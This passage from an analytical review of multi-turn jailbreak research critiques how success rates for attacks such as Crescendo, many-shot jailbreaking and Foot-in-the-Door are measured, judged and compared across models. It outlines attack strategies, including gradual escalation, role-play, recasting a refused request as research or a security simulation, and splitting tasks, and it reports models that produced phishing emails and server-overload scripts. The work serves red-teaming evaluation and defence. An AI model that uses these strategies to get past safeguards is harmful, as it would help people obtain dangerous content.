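On HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 91 tasks, and its per-run success rate on those tasks was about 69 per cent (63.2 divided by 0.91). Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded at least once on 70 tasks, with a per-run rate of about 56 per cent on those tasks. Crescendo therefore worked on more tasks and was somewhat more reliable where it worked. The 21-task gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

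Which rate matters depends on the risk. Some content, such as working instructions for a weapon, does harm once it exists. An attacker who can keep trying and can recognise a correct answer needs only one success, so the at-least-once rate is the relevant one. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that single-attempt figures can understate exposure. The per-run rate is a better guide to effort. An attacker needs about 1.8 runs on average at a rate of 56.2 per cent, and about 20 at 5 per cent. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting both rates and fixing the number of attempts before the test begins, so that nobody can choose it afterwards to make the results look better.

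A run counts as a success if at least one of up to ten replies is acceptable, so GPT-4's per-run rate of 56.2 per cent is not the percentage of messages it complied with.

Russinovich and colleagues later succeeded by hand on all nine HarmBench tasks on which the automated attack had failed, and they attribute those failures to the automation rather than to Crescendo itself. This is evidence that Crescendo can succeed on more than 91 per cent of the tasks. Raising its score to 100 per cent would be unfair, however, because the researchers did not also retry by hand the 30 tasks on which many-shot jailbreaking had failed.

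### The headline advantage

In the abstract of the published paper, Russinovich and colleagues say that Crescendomation achieved "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4 and 49-71% on Gemini-Pro" than other leading attacks on AdvBench. The 29% figure is neither a gap of 29 percentage points nor a success rate 1.29 times that of the rival attack.

On GPT-4, Crescendo's success rate was 56.2 per cent, while its rivals' rates ran from about 22 to 40 per cent, or about 16 to 34 points lower. The researchers divided these gaps by Crescendo's own rate to get their figures of 29 and 61 per cent. They calculated the Gemini Pro figures the same way, from gaps of 40 to 59 points.

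| | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo's success rate per run | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| Rivals' success rates per run | About 22% to 40% | About 24% to 42% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 to 34 | 40 to 59 |
| Gap divided by Crescendo's rate (the headline) | 29% to 61% | 49% to 71% |
| Gap divided by the rival's rate | About 41% to 156% | About 96% to 245% |

"X per cent higher than a rival" normally expresses the difference as a share of the rival's rate, as in the last row. Read that way, the headline understates Crescendo's lead. But readers who take it to mean percentage points will overestimate the lead, especially on GPT-4, where the closest rival was 16 points behind. The gap in points is the safest figure to quote because it doesn't depend on the choice of denominator.

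### Was the comparison fair?

Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. They give an example of a comparison that fails the first condition. The paper introducing an attack called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89 per cent for it, against 31 per cent for an older method. But Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, whereas the older attack had a single try.

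The original Crescendo study's headline comparison avoids that error by using per-run rates for both attacks, but a run differs between them. A many-shot jailbreaking run consists of one very long message and one reply, while a Crescendo run gives the attacker up to ten replies and a chance to adjust to each. Assuming both attacks had ten runs per task on HarmBench, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on 70 per cent of tasks with ten replies per task, while a single Crescendo run succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time with up to ten replies. The two attacks therefore look about equally strong when the attacker gets a similar number of replies.

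This comparison is also imperfect, because a many-shot message can be longer than an entire Crescendo conversation and contains openly harmful examples that a filter could catch. Still, part of Crescendo's lead per run may come from having more chances within the run.

Two choices may also have favored Crescendo by lowering the success rates of the attacks it was compared with. Russinovich and colleagues ran Chain of Attack, another multi-turn method, at its default settings. This is defensible because it avoids tuning a rival method badly, but the defaults weren't chosen for these targets and tasks, while the Crescendo team knew its own program well. The researchers also had to rebuild many-shot jailbreaking with substitute examples. Because that attack depends on its examples, the rebuilt version may have been weaker than the original. We can't tell how much these choices lowered the rates,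 if at all, without running the original attacks under the same conditions.

Another possible objection is that repeating plain requests might have worked as well as any of these attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set very high. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of them, close to the 88 per cent that another study had reported for its best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that many of the requests were harmless, which may partly explain the high rate.

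The objection is weaker here because Russinovich and colleagues included repeated plain requests for their own 15 tasks, and LLaMA-2 70b refused every one. However, they sent only ten per task and set the randomness much lower. Ten Crescendo runs can involve 100 messages, so 100 plain requests per task would have been a stricter test.

In some experiments, GPT-4 was the target as well as the attacker and judge. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that judge models may favor text from their own family, and they call it a conflict of interest when a model evaluates a version of itself. This bias would affect every attack on GPT-4 that the same judge scored, so it is more likely to distort comparisons between targets than between attacks. It also cannot explain why Gemini Pro appeared more vulnerable than GPT-4 on AdvBench, because favoring GPT-4's answers should have raised the attack success rate against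 GPT-4.

### How far to trust the judges

A reported success rate combines the attack's true success rate with the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues express this for a single judged reply as follows, where α is the true rate:

expected reported rate = (share of real successes the judge accepts) × α + (share of failures the judge accepts) × (1 − α)

They give an example in which two models have the same true success rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. On the first model, the judge accepts 76 per cent of real successes and 16 per cent of failures, which gives a reported rate of 46 per cent. On the second, it accepts 90 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, which gives 60 per cent. The second model therefore wrongly appears 14 percentage points more vulnerable.

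The same error can distort a comparison between two attacks if one produces replies that are harder to judge. An error of that size would account for most of Crescendo's 16-point lead over its closest rival on GPT-4, but not for its 40-to-59-point lead on Gemini Pro, so the Gemini Pro ranking is more reliable.

Mistaken acceptances also accumulate over a conversation, because a single one turns a failed run into a success. If a judge wrongly accepted 1 per cent of replies at random, a run with ten judged replies would have about a 10 per cent chance of a false success, and ten such runs would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. The judges accepted no replies in the 20 runs of the two tasks that LLaMA-2 70b withstood, which is some evidence that they made fewer such mistakes on at least one target. But that model may have refused many of the messages, and the judges never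 score refusals.

Russinovich and colleagues tried to address these problems with a second judge and a manual review. The review was meant to catch false successes. It covered only the best-scoring replies, so it was poorly suited to finding real successes that the judges had rejected.

On the explicit scene with Claude 3, the researchers considered at least three replies successful that the judges had rejected. They kept the judges' figure for consistency with the other models. That was a sensible way to preserve the comparison, but it means they published a rate for that task that they believed was too low.

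The judges' success flags and percentage scores did not always agree either. In an early version of the paper, every task had at least two successful runs against GPT-4, but the highest score for any reply on the task about the benefits of self-harm was 40. On GPT-3.5, the explicit scene task also had a top score of 40, but every run counted as a failure. This may be because the second judge could change a flag without changing the score. Using a score threshold instead of the flag would have produced different success rates from the same conversations.

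The researchers also scored the replies with two commercial moderation services, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Azure Content Filter, which rate text for properties such as violence, hate and sexual content. These services don't check whether a reply completes the task, so their scores can differ sharply from the judge's. GPT-4's best article calling climate change a hoax scored 100 with the judge, but all of its replies on that task scored 0 with Azure, which has no category for misinformation. On the manifesto task, LLaMA-2 70b scored 0 with the judge, yet at least one of its replies received Azure's maximum of 7 for violence. The Azure score alone doesn't show whether that reply discussed violence without completing the task or the judge missed a success.

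Defining success more clearly helps but does not remove the problem. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a later group ran automated Crescendo through PyRIT, with 20 attacks for each model and objective, and gave the judge model written criteria for success. The judge's verdicts still did not always match those criteria, and the group carried out five of the attacks by hand to be sure of the results. Manual checks would be much harder at the scale of the original experiments, where the HarmBench test alone involved 1,000 Crescendo runs.

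## Tests of commercial models in 2025 and 2026

The largest public test of models newer than those in the original Crescendo experiments comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells security software for AI systems. Its researchers first tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025), Cisco's report came out on 5 November 2025 and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. Cisco reported the highest multi-turn success rate, 92.78 per cent, against Mistral Large-2.

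Six months later, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, extended the work to 15 closed models: four from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, three from Amazon, one from Google, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in two configurations. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add.

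Every model failed against some single-turn and some multi-turn attacks. SC Media reported that Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed on 3.6 per cent of single-turn prompts and 16.2 per cent of multi-turn attacks. The table lists selected results, including the highest and lowest multi-turn failure rates.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
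| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | +54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | +13 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.0% | 7.9% | −26 |

### What Cisco counted

The multi-turn percentages are shares of attacks, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If Cisco divided the attacks and conversations evenly among the models, each model faced about 466 attacks in about 97 conversations.

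It is unclear what counts as one attack. Conley and Chang define an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, but they also say the success flags belong to individual attacker-response records. An attack might therefore be a single message and its reply, or a complete attempt, with several attempts grouped under one conversation.

The second reading seems more likely. Most subject categories have exactly five attacks per model, and the study reports five families of attack strategy, which would fit one attempt per family. The first reading is also hard to reconcile with Grok's 88 per cent. If that were the share of individual messages that succeeded, most opening messages would have succeeded too, but the opening of an escalating conversation is supposed to be harmless. Under either reading, the figure is not directly comparable with Crescendomation's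 success rate per run.

The unit also affects the margin of error. For a success rate p measured on n independent attempts, the usual approximation is:

95% margin = ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Conley and Chang use the number of attacks as the sample size, which gives margins of error of 3 to 4 percentage points for rates between 16 and 25 per cent. But attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the 466 attacks would provide only as much information as 97 independent ones, and the margin would grow to between 7 and 9 points. The correct margin is probably between these two extremes.

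GPT-5.4's rate is 8.5 points above Claude Opus 4.6's. With 466 independent attacks per model, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so GPT-5.4 looks more vulnerable. With 97, the margin is about 11 points, and the gap could be chance. Eight of the 15 models have rates between 7.9 and 16.2 per cent, and their order is weak evidence of which is more vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning have rates far above the others on either calculation.

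The judge's errors cannot be added to these margins. Conley and Chang took the success flags from Cisco's existing data without judging the replies again, and their report does not cover the mix of automated and human review. They ask readers to treat the rates as results under Cisco's labelling rules.

### Two sets of prompts

The last column of the table does not isolate the effect of giving the attacker more turns, because Cisco's method does not use the same requests in both tests. Cisco sorts the single-turn prompts by disguise and type of content, and the multi-turn attacks by strategy and a different list of categories. The report does not match any single-turn prompt with a multi-turn objective.

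The single-turn prompts are also attacks. Many impersonate someone, paraphrase a forbidden request or imitate a system prompt. A low single-turn attack success rate therefore means that a model resisted these disguises, whereas Russinovich and colleagues used plain requests as their baseline.

Amazon's Nova Micro had an attack success rate of 64.9 per cent in single-turn tests but only 30.9 per cent in multi-turn tests. Extra turns should not halve the success rate on the same requests, because an attacker can open with the best single-turn prompt and stop there. The drop is probably due to the choice of prompts, as the single-turn set may have included ways of disguising requests that worked especially well on Nova models and were missing from the multi-turn set.

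*BioRT-Bench* (Ahamed, Nguyen and colleagues) avoids this problem by running direct requests, Crescendo, PAIR and a simple encoding trick on the same 40 prompts. A difference between methods therefore cannot come from a difference in subject.

Cisco tested every model with the same prompt banks, so its comparisons between models are sounder than its comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn results. The model comparisons support the study's main practical claim, that a ranking based on single-turn tests can mislead. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both did better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but worse in the multi-turn test.

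The absolute rates need more caution. Conley and Chang say that Cisco's team chose the prompts partly for breadth and partly for their high success rates, so the results describe behaviour under selected attacks and do not estimate how often misuse succeeds in ordinary life. Cisco also has a commercial interest in reporting high multi-turn rates. It argues that protection has to move outside the model, and says that the findings inform AI Defense, a product it sells that offers such protection. This is a reason to discount the overall level of the rates more than the order of the models, since Cisco's argument does not depend on which company comes last.

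Cisco says that models with wider gaps between the two tests tended to come from companies whose public statements emphasise capability, and models with narrower gaps from companies that emphasise safety. This interpretation goes further than the data, because with only five companies, many other differences could produce the same pattern. OpenAI's own models also vary a good deal. GPT-5.4 had a multi-turn rate of 24.7 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini had 12.2 per cent.

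### Crescendo among five strategies

The multi-turn rates above combine five families of attack, only one of which is "Crescendo / Incremental Escalation". The other four are role-play, misleading context, reframing a refused request, and splitting a task into pieces and reassembling it. Conley and Chang left out a sixth family because it had too few attacks per model.

Crescendo was the least successful of the five attack families, working in 20.04 per cent of attacks across all 15 models. Role-play was the most successful, at 29.89 per cent. If each family had about 1,400 attacks, a ten-point gap is too large to be due to chance, though dependence between attacks makes this less certain.

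The ranking suggests that a defence aimed only at gradual escalation would miss other multi-turn attacks that Cisco found more effective. It does not show that Crescendo is weak in general, because Conley and Chang use the name for a family of escalating conversations and do not describe how their attacker chose each step, which model wrote the messages or what it did after a refusal. All of these can change the result, as the different programs called "Crescendo" show.

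The average also obscures large differences between models. Within every attack family, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79.5 percentage points. Crescendo-style attacks therefore succeeded at least 79.5 per cent of the time against one model and at most 20.5 per cent against another. The choice of target affected the success rate far more than the choice of strategy. Finer comparisons are unreliable because, if the attacks were split evenly, there were only about 93 for each combination of model and family. Even if those attacks were all independent, the margin of error at a success rate of 20 per cent would be about 8 points.

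### Grok with and without reasoning

xAI lets customers use Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on or off. Cisco's report shows that turning reasoning on reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent, and of single-turn attacks from 34.1 to 24.0 per cent. SC Media correctly reported that Grok was less vulnerable with reasoning on, but Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly wrote that it became much more vulnerable.

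The multi-turn difference of 45 points is several times the margin of error, even with only 97 independent attacks in each configuration. Both configurations went through the same tests, so comparing them is also better evidence of a cause than comparing companies. The report does not establish why reasoning helped, and one model is too few to show that it generally does. Grok with reasoning still had the third-highest multi-turn rate of the 15.

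Conley and Chang say developers should publish the safety effects of such settings along with the model's other test results. Otherwise, a company that switches reasoning off to save time or money may not know that it has changed the model's resistance to attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes the weaker configuration as the default.

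### Fifteen conversations in ADVERSA

A much smaller study from March 2026, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), recorded what happened at each turn. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five tasks, including a phishing email, a fake academic abstract and a script to overload a server. Each model had one conversation of up to ten rounds per task, making 15 in total.

Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to write the attacks, because in his preliminary tests GPT-4 had refused about 85 per cent of requests to write them. The three target models also judged the replies, scoring each from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for complete, usable content. An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave the reply 4 or more.

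| Target model | Successful conversations | Round of each success | Rounds lost to attacker refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 2 | 0 |

Attacks succeeded in four of 15 conversations, or 27 per cent, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 55 per cent. For Claude alone, the range is about 5 to 85 per cent. The table is therefore not useful for judging which model is safest, as Owiredu-Ashley stresses. He had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them.

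None of the four successes came from gradual escalation. Three were single-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker presented the task as academic research or a network test and the model complied at once. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email, then wrote one when the attacker called it a security-awareness simulation. That conversation had two turns, but the attacker asked for the restricted content in the first and reworded the request in the second.

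In the unsuccessful conversations, scores settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have recognised the attacker's persistence and refused more firmly. This is possible, but his attacker was poorly suited to testing the alternative, because it had trained on single-turn examples and the program had no backtracking, so every refusal stayed in the target's conversation history.

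The average score per round fell partly because each conversation was stopped as soon as the attack succeeded. Later rounds therefore included only conversations in which the model had resisted so far. The average would fall after an early success even if no model became more resistant.

In preliminary runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker gradually gave up its task after about 15 turns and began to thank the target for its thoughtful answers. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. The attacker still refused three times to write a message, each time when the target was Gemini.

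These refusals took up 3 of the 41 rounds in Gemini's five conversations, which averaged 8.2 rounds each. The paper describes them as three of Gemini's ten possible attack turns, which seems to be a mistake. The refusals could have hidden a successful attack, but they do not make the Gemini results much less reliable than the others.

All three judges gave at least 4 to each of the four successful replies. Most disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2, which separate a flat refusal from a polite one. For example, two judges gave GPT-5.2's first reply about the phishing email a 1, and Gemini gave it a 2. Agreement on four clear cases is encouraging but does not show that the judges would agree on a partial answer. Each model also judged its own replies, and the sample is too small to measure any resulting bias.

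### Newer models

The models in these two studies are at least a generation old. Two public trackers cover newer models, but neither gives a separate headline figure for gradual escalation.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI opened an AI security leaderboard in July 2026. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models. The attacks were assembled from more than 60 published techniques and covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while more than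 $14,200 of searching found none on the other two.

According to the release, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but this refers only to universal jailbreaks. An attack that worked on 70 per cent of requests would not count as universal, so a model could fail on many individual requests and still score zero. The measure also suits reusable techniques better than Crescendo, which writes a new conversation for every task. The large gap between models is consistent with Cisco's finding that Grok and Gemini were the most exposed, although the model versions differ.

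The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It tests 54 models, including successors to GPT-6 Astra and a member of the Gemini 4 family, with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. It reports the chance of success within one attempt.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
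| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | – |

These rates are low compared with those in the Cisco study, but the subjects, attacks and counting rules all differ. Each rate also combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so 1.4 per cent could mean that both kinds almost always failed, or that one kind hardly ever worked and the other did noticeably better.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* says that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. That might refer to longer conversations or simply to more attempts, which would raise the at-least-once rate on their own.

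Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it measures, since it runs private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chip company NVIDIA. Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch announcement that it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are hard or the harm is serious.

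### What a success rate leaves out

In August 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* put Cisco's 88 per cent figure in its headline. The article reports that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons within five turns. But the 88 per cent is not a success rate for bioweapon queries, because it is the rate for Grok without reasoning, measured across every subject in the test, including murder, branded content and attempts to extract a system prompt.

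Even a success rate for one subject would not measure how much a successful attack helped the attacker. For example, the reading-group assistant might reveal the ending of a famous novel in 88 per cent of conversations, but anyone could find that ending in an online summary. A publisher's assistant that revealed the ending of an unpublished sequel in 2 per cent of conversations might do more damage.

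The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a way to rate this difference for cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, version 1.0 of the forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
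| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | Abilities similar to the model's without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

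The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. The scores are added to give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change the rating, so a jailbreak that offers no new capability is rated low however easy it is to use.

None of the four scores is a success rate, and an attack with a high success rate may not get a high rating. In ADVERSA, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a script to overload a server, and all three judges gave the reply 5 out of 5 for completeness. Tom's Hardware uses the same kind of attack as an example of zero capability gain, because criminals can already buy it as a service. The judges' score shows that the model broke its rules, but not whether the attacker gained much by it, which the Forum's score would measure.

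The capability gain from a jailbreak also changes with time. Anthropic's draft scale, which is similar to the Forum's and was published earlier, gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The flaw became public in December 2021 and every security scanner now detects it, so the same output would rate zero today. By this standard, many successful jailbreaks of 2024 models would now rate low, but a rare success against a much more capable model could be critical.

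Under Anthropic's draft, accuracy also affects the capability gain, which is lower if a jailbreak yields many answers and an expert has to pick out the few that work. The judges in studies of Crescendo usually see only the task and the reply. They can tell whether a reply looks like a complete set of instructions more easily than whether the instructions would work.

Crescendo would score high on ease of discovery because its method and program are both published. Its capability gain would depend on the target model and the task, so a single rating could not cover all models. Its scope is harder to judge because the same program can be used for many tasks but has to generate a new conversation for each.

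The Forum's framework is not yet ready for such use. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and intends to test the first version on different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware says the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. The framework also covers only cyberattacks, so it excludes hate speech, misinformation and most of the other tasks researchers have used to test Crescendo.

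## Controlled comparisons of order, length and number of attempts

A gradual escalation attack differs from a single direct request in at least three ways. The target reads a longer conversation before it answers, the attacker collects more replies that might count as a success, and the requests become more sensitive. A high success rate alone does not show how much each difference contributes. The gradual steps would be unnecessary if any long conversation on a related subject worked as well, and the conversation itself would be unnecessary if ten separate requests did. Several research groups tested these possibilities in 2026 by changing one part of an attack and keeping the others the same.

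### Escalating or asking again

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, using an attack called Foot-in-the-Door (FITD). The name is a social psychology term for people's tendency to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. FITD starts with safe, related topics and raises the sensitivity step by step until it reaches the restricted request.

The researchers compared FITD with two simpler methods. One made the restricted request once. The other reworded it slightly after each refusal and asked again, up to ten times. FITD also had ten turns but used most of them to build up to the request. All three methods used the same 100 harmful tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker model and GPT-4o as the judge. A task counted as a success if any reply scored at least 4 out of 5.

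| Target model | Direct request | Repeated requests | Escalation (FITD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request added only 2 to 6 percentage points. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 6-point difference is about 10 points, so repetition may not have helped at all. Escalation beat repetition by 35 to 59 points, far more than chance would explain. The two methods used similar numbers of turns, so conversation length cannot explain the gap.

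The repeated requests are not a neutral comparison, however. Li and colleagues describe them as one long interaction, so the target's context presumably included its earlier refusals, which may have made it more likely to refuse again. In the FITD conversations, the target's earlier answers were mostly helpful. A fairer test of length would put a series of harmless exchanges, without escalation, before the restricted request.

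### Rising, constant and shuffled sensitivity

Li and colleagues' second test comes closer to this. It uses MRCJ, the fixed-schedule attack described earlier, which asks a series of preparatory questions and then makes the restricted request. Each question is labeled by how malicious it is, so the researchers could reorder the questions without changing the number of turns. They used 50 restricted requests and seven open models.

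In the rising version, each question was more malicious than the last. In the constant version, all the questions were mild. In the shuffled version, the questions covered the same range of maliciousness as in the rising version, but in no particular order.

| Target model | Rising | Constantly low | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
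| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues write that the rising order achieved the strongest results "across all models", but constantly mild questions tied with it on both Vicuna models, and the shuffled order tied with it on Mistral. On ChatGLM, Qwen2 and Gemma, it beat the next-best order by only two to four requests out of 50. Llama-3 is the only one of the seven models on which the rising order beat both alternatives by more than chance could easily explain.

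The researchers also published each method's gain over the model's starting success rate. Those gains imply that Mistral complied with about 68 per cent of the requests at the start, which left little room for any order to help. Vicuna-7b started at about 6 per cent and reached 96 per cent with only mild questions. On Llama-3, mild questions raised the rate from zero to 46 per cent, and the rising order added another 36 points. Related context alone therefore raises the success rate substantially on some models, and it accounts for more than half of the gain on Llama-3.

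Length alone still doesn't explain the results, because the shuffled conversations had as many turns as the others but did very badly on the Vicuna models. A malicious question near the start may have drawn a refusal, which then stayed in the conversation history. If so, gradual escalation may help on these models mainly by avoiding an early refusal, which a conversation that never escalates does equally well.

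The test also doesn't show why the rising order helped on Llama-3. In that order, the most malicious preparatory question always comes right before the restricted request, so the last step is small. In a shuffled conversation, a mild question could come right before the request, making that step large. The researchers could have separated the effect of a small last step from that of the overall order by shuffling the earlier questions and keeping the most malicious one at the end.

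In a further experiment, the best spacing of steps varied by model. An evenly rising schedule succeeded on 68 per cent of requests to Llama-3 and 96 per cent of those to ChatGLM. The similar rising order in the first comparison had scored 82 and 74 per cent on the same models. These gaps of 14 and 22 points are larger than the rising order's lead over the next-best order on every model except Llama-3. Li and colleagues are suitably cautious in concluding that the results are consistent with organisation contributing something beyond the amount of context.

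### Five attacks with the same budget

A fair comparison of whole attacks needs equal budgets. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Crescendo, FITD, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming from interchangeable parts and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench tasks.

Each attack had two budgets. The larger one followed the original paper's settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed at most ten exchanges, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. Success was scored first with the judge that each attack normally uses, and then by requiring three different judges to agree. The table gives the share of tasks on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

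| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Tight budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

Cutting the limit from 50 exchanges to 10 changed Crescendo's success rate by between −3 and +5 points on the four target models, which is within the margin of error. ActorBreaker lost 20 to 36 points and X-Teaming lost 16 to 31, because both rely on switching to another approach when one fails. Prolonged searching therefore does not explain Crescendo's success. However, ten exchanges still give it several chances, and the experiment did not test it with fewer.

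Li and colleagues' results for ActorAttack, also called ActorBreaker, fit this pattern. The attack approaches the same task through several different framings, and its success rate rose as the number of framings increased from one to five, then began to level off. The researchers concluded that extra framings mainly raise the chance of finding one that works, which means this part of the gain comes from making more attempts.

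### What happens when the judges must agree

The choice of judge changed the ranking more than the budget did. On GPT-4o with the generous budget, requiring all three judges to agree cut FITD's success rate from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent, while Crescendo's fell by 9.4 points. With the tight budget and three judges, Crescendo had the highest success rate on three of the four targets, but X-Teaming did better on GPT-5, with 25.2 per cent against Crescendo's 18.3. The differences between these two attacks could be due to chance on every model.

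Requiring agreement may be somewhat unfair to attacks with lenient judges. An attack's own judge also helps decide its next step, so a lenient judge may end the attack at a partial answer when further turns could have produced a complete one. Crescendo and X-Teaming used a five-point scale, and the panel of three also included a judge with such a scale. FITD's score could therefore have fallen both because its judge marked generously and because its attacks stopped too soon.

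This matters for Li and colleagues' first test, in which FITD succeeded on 71 per cent of tasks against GPT-4o. They used the same judge for all three methods, but a judge that accepts partial answers could still favour escalation, because the intermediate questions invite partial answers, while a direct request usually gets a plain refusal. This probably doesn't explain all of FITD's 53-point lead over repeated requests, but the lead might have been smaller with a stricter judge.

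### Which part of the attack matters most

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the component of Crescendo that writes its messages with the corresponding component from each of the other attacks, and success fell substantially. Replacing the parts that reword a failed message or decide whether to retry or start again had a more moderate effect.

The two attacks with the best message writers, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after seeing the target's last reply, while the other three write their messages in advance. This suggests that building on the replies is important, though the writers also differ in other ways, such as their instructions and examples. A component may also work worse in Crescendo than in the attack it was designed for.

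Li and colleagues found a similar pattern by building three versions of X-Teaming, all limited to seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed a single fixed plan. The second chose among several plans based on their previous scores. In the third, a language model read the whole conversation and decided how to proceed.

| Target model | Fixed plan | Choice based on scores | Choice based on the conversation |
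|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The version that read the conversation did best on every target, but this does not isolate the effect of reading the replies, because the fixed version had one plan and the others had several. The fixed plan still succeeded against GPT-4o on more than half of the tasks, so a multi-turn attack can often succeed without adapting its plan.

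### Stopping an attack after each phase

Shen and colleagues stopped their attack program after successive phases and measured its success in 42 combinations of target model and task.

| Last phase allowed | Planned turns up to that point | At least one key requirement met | All key requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing limits | 4 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Finding contradictions | 7 | 35.7% | 26.2% |
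| Reframing | 9 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| Extraction | 12 | 97.6% | 78.6% |

What the attacker does in the extra turns evidently matters more than how many there are, since success did not rise steadily with length. Three extra turns spent on contradictions added 7 points to the lenient score, while two extra turns spent on reframing added 62.

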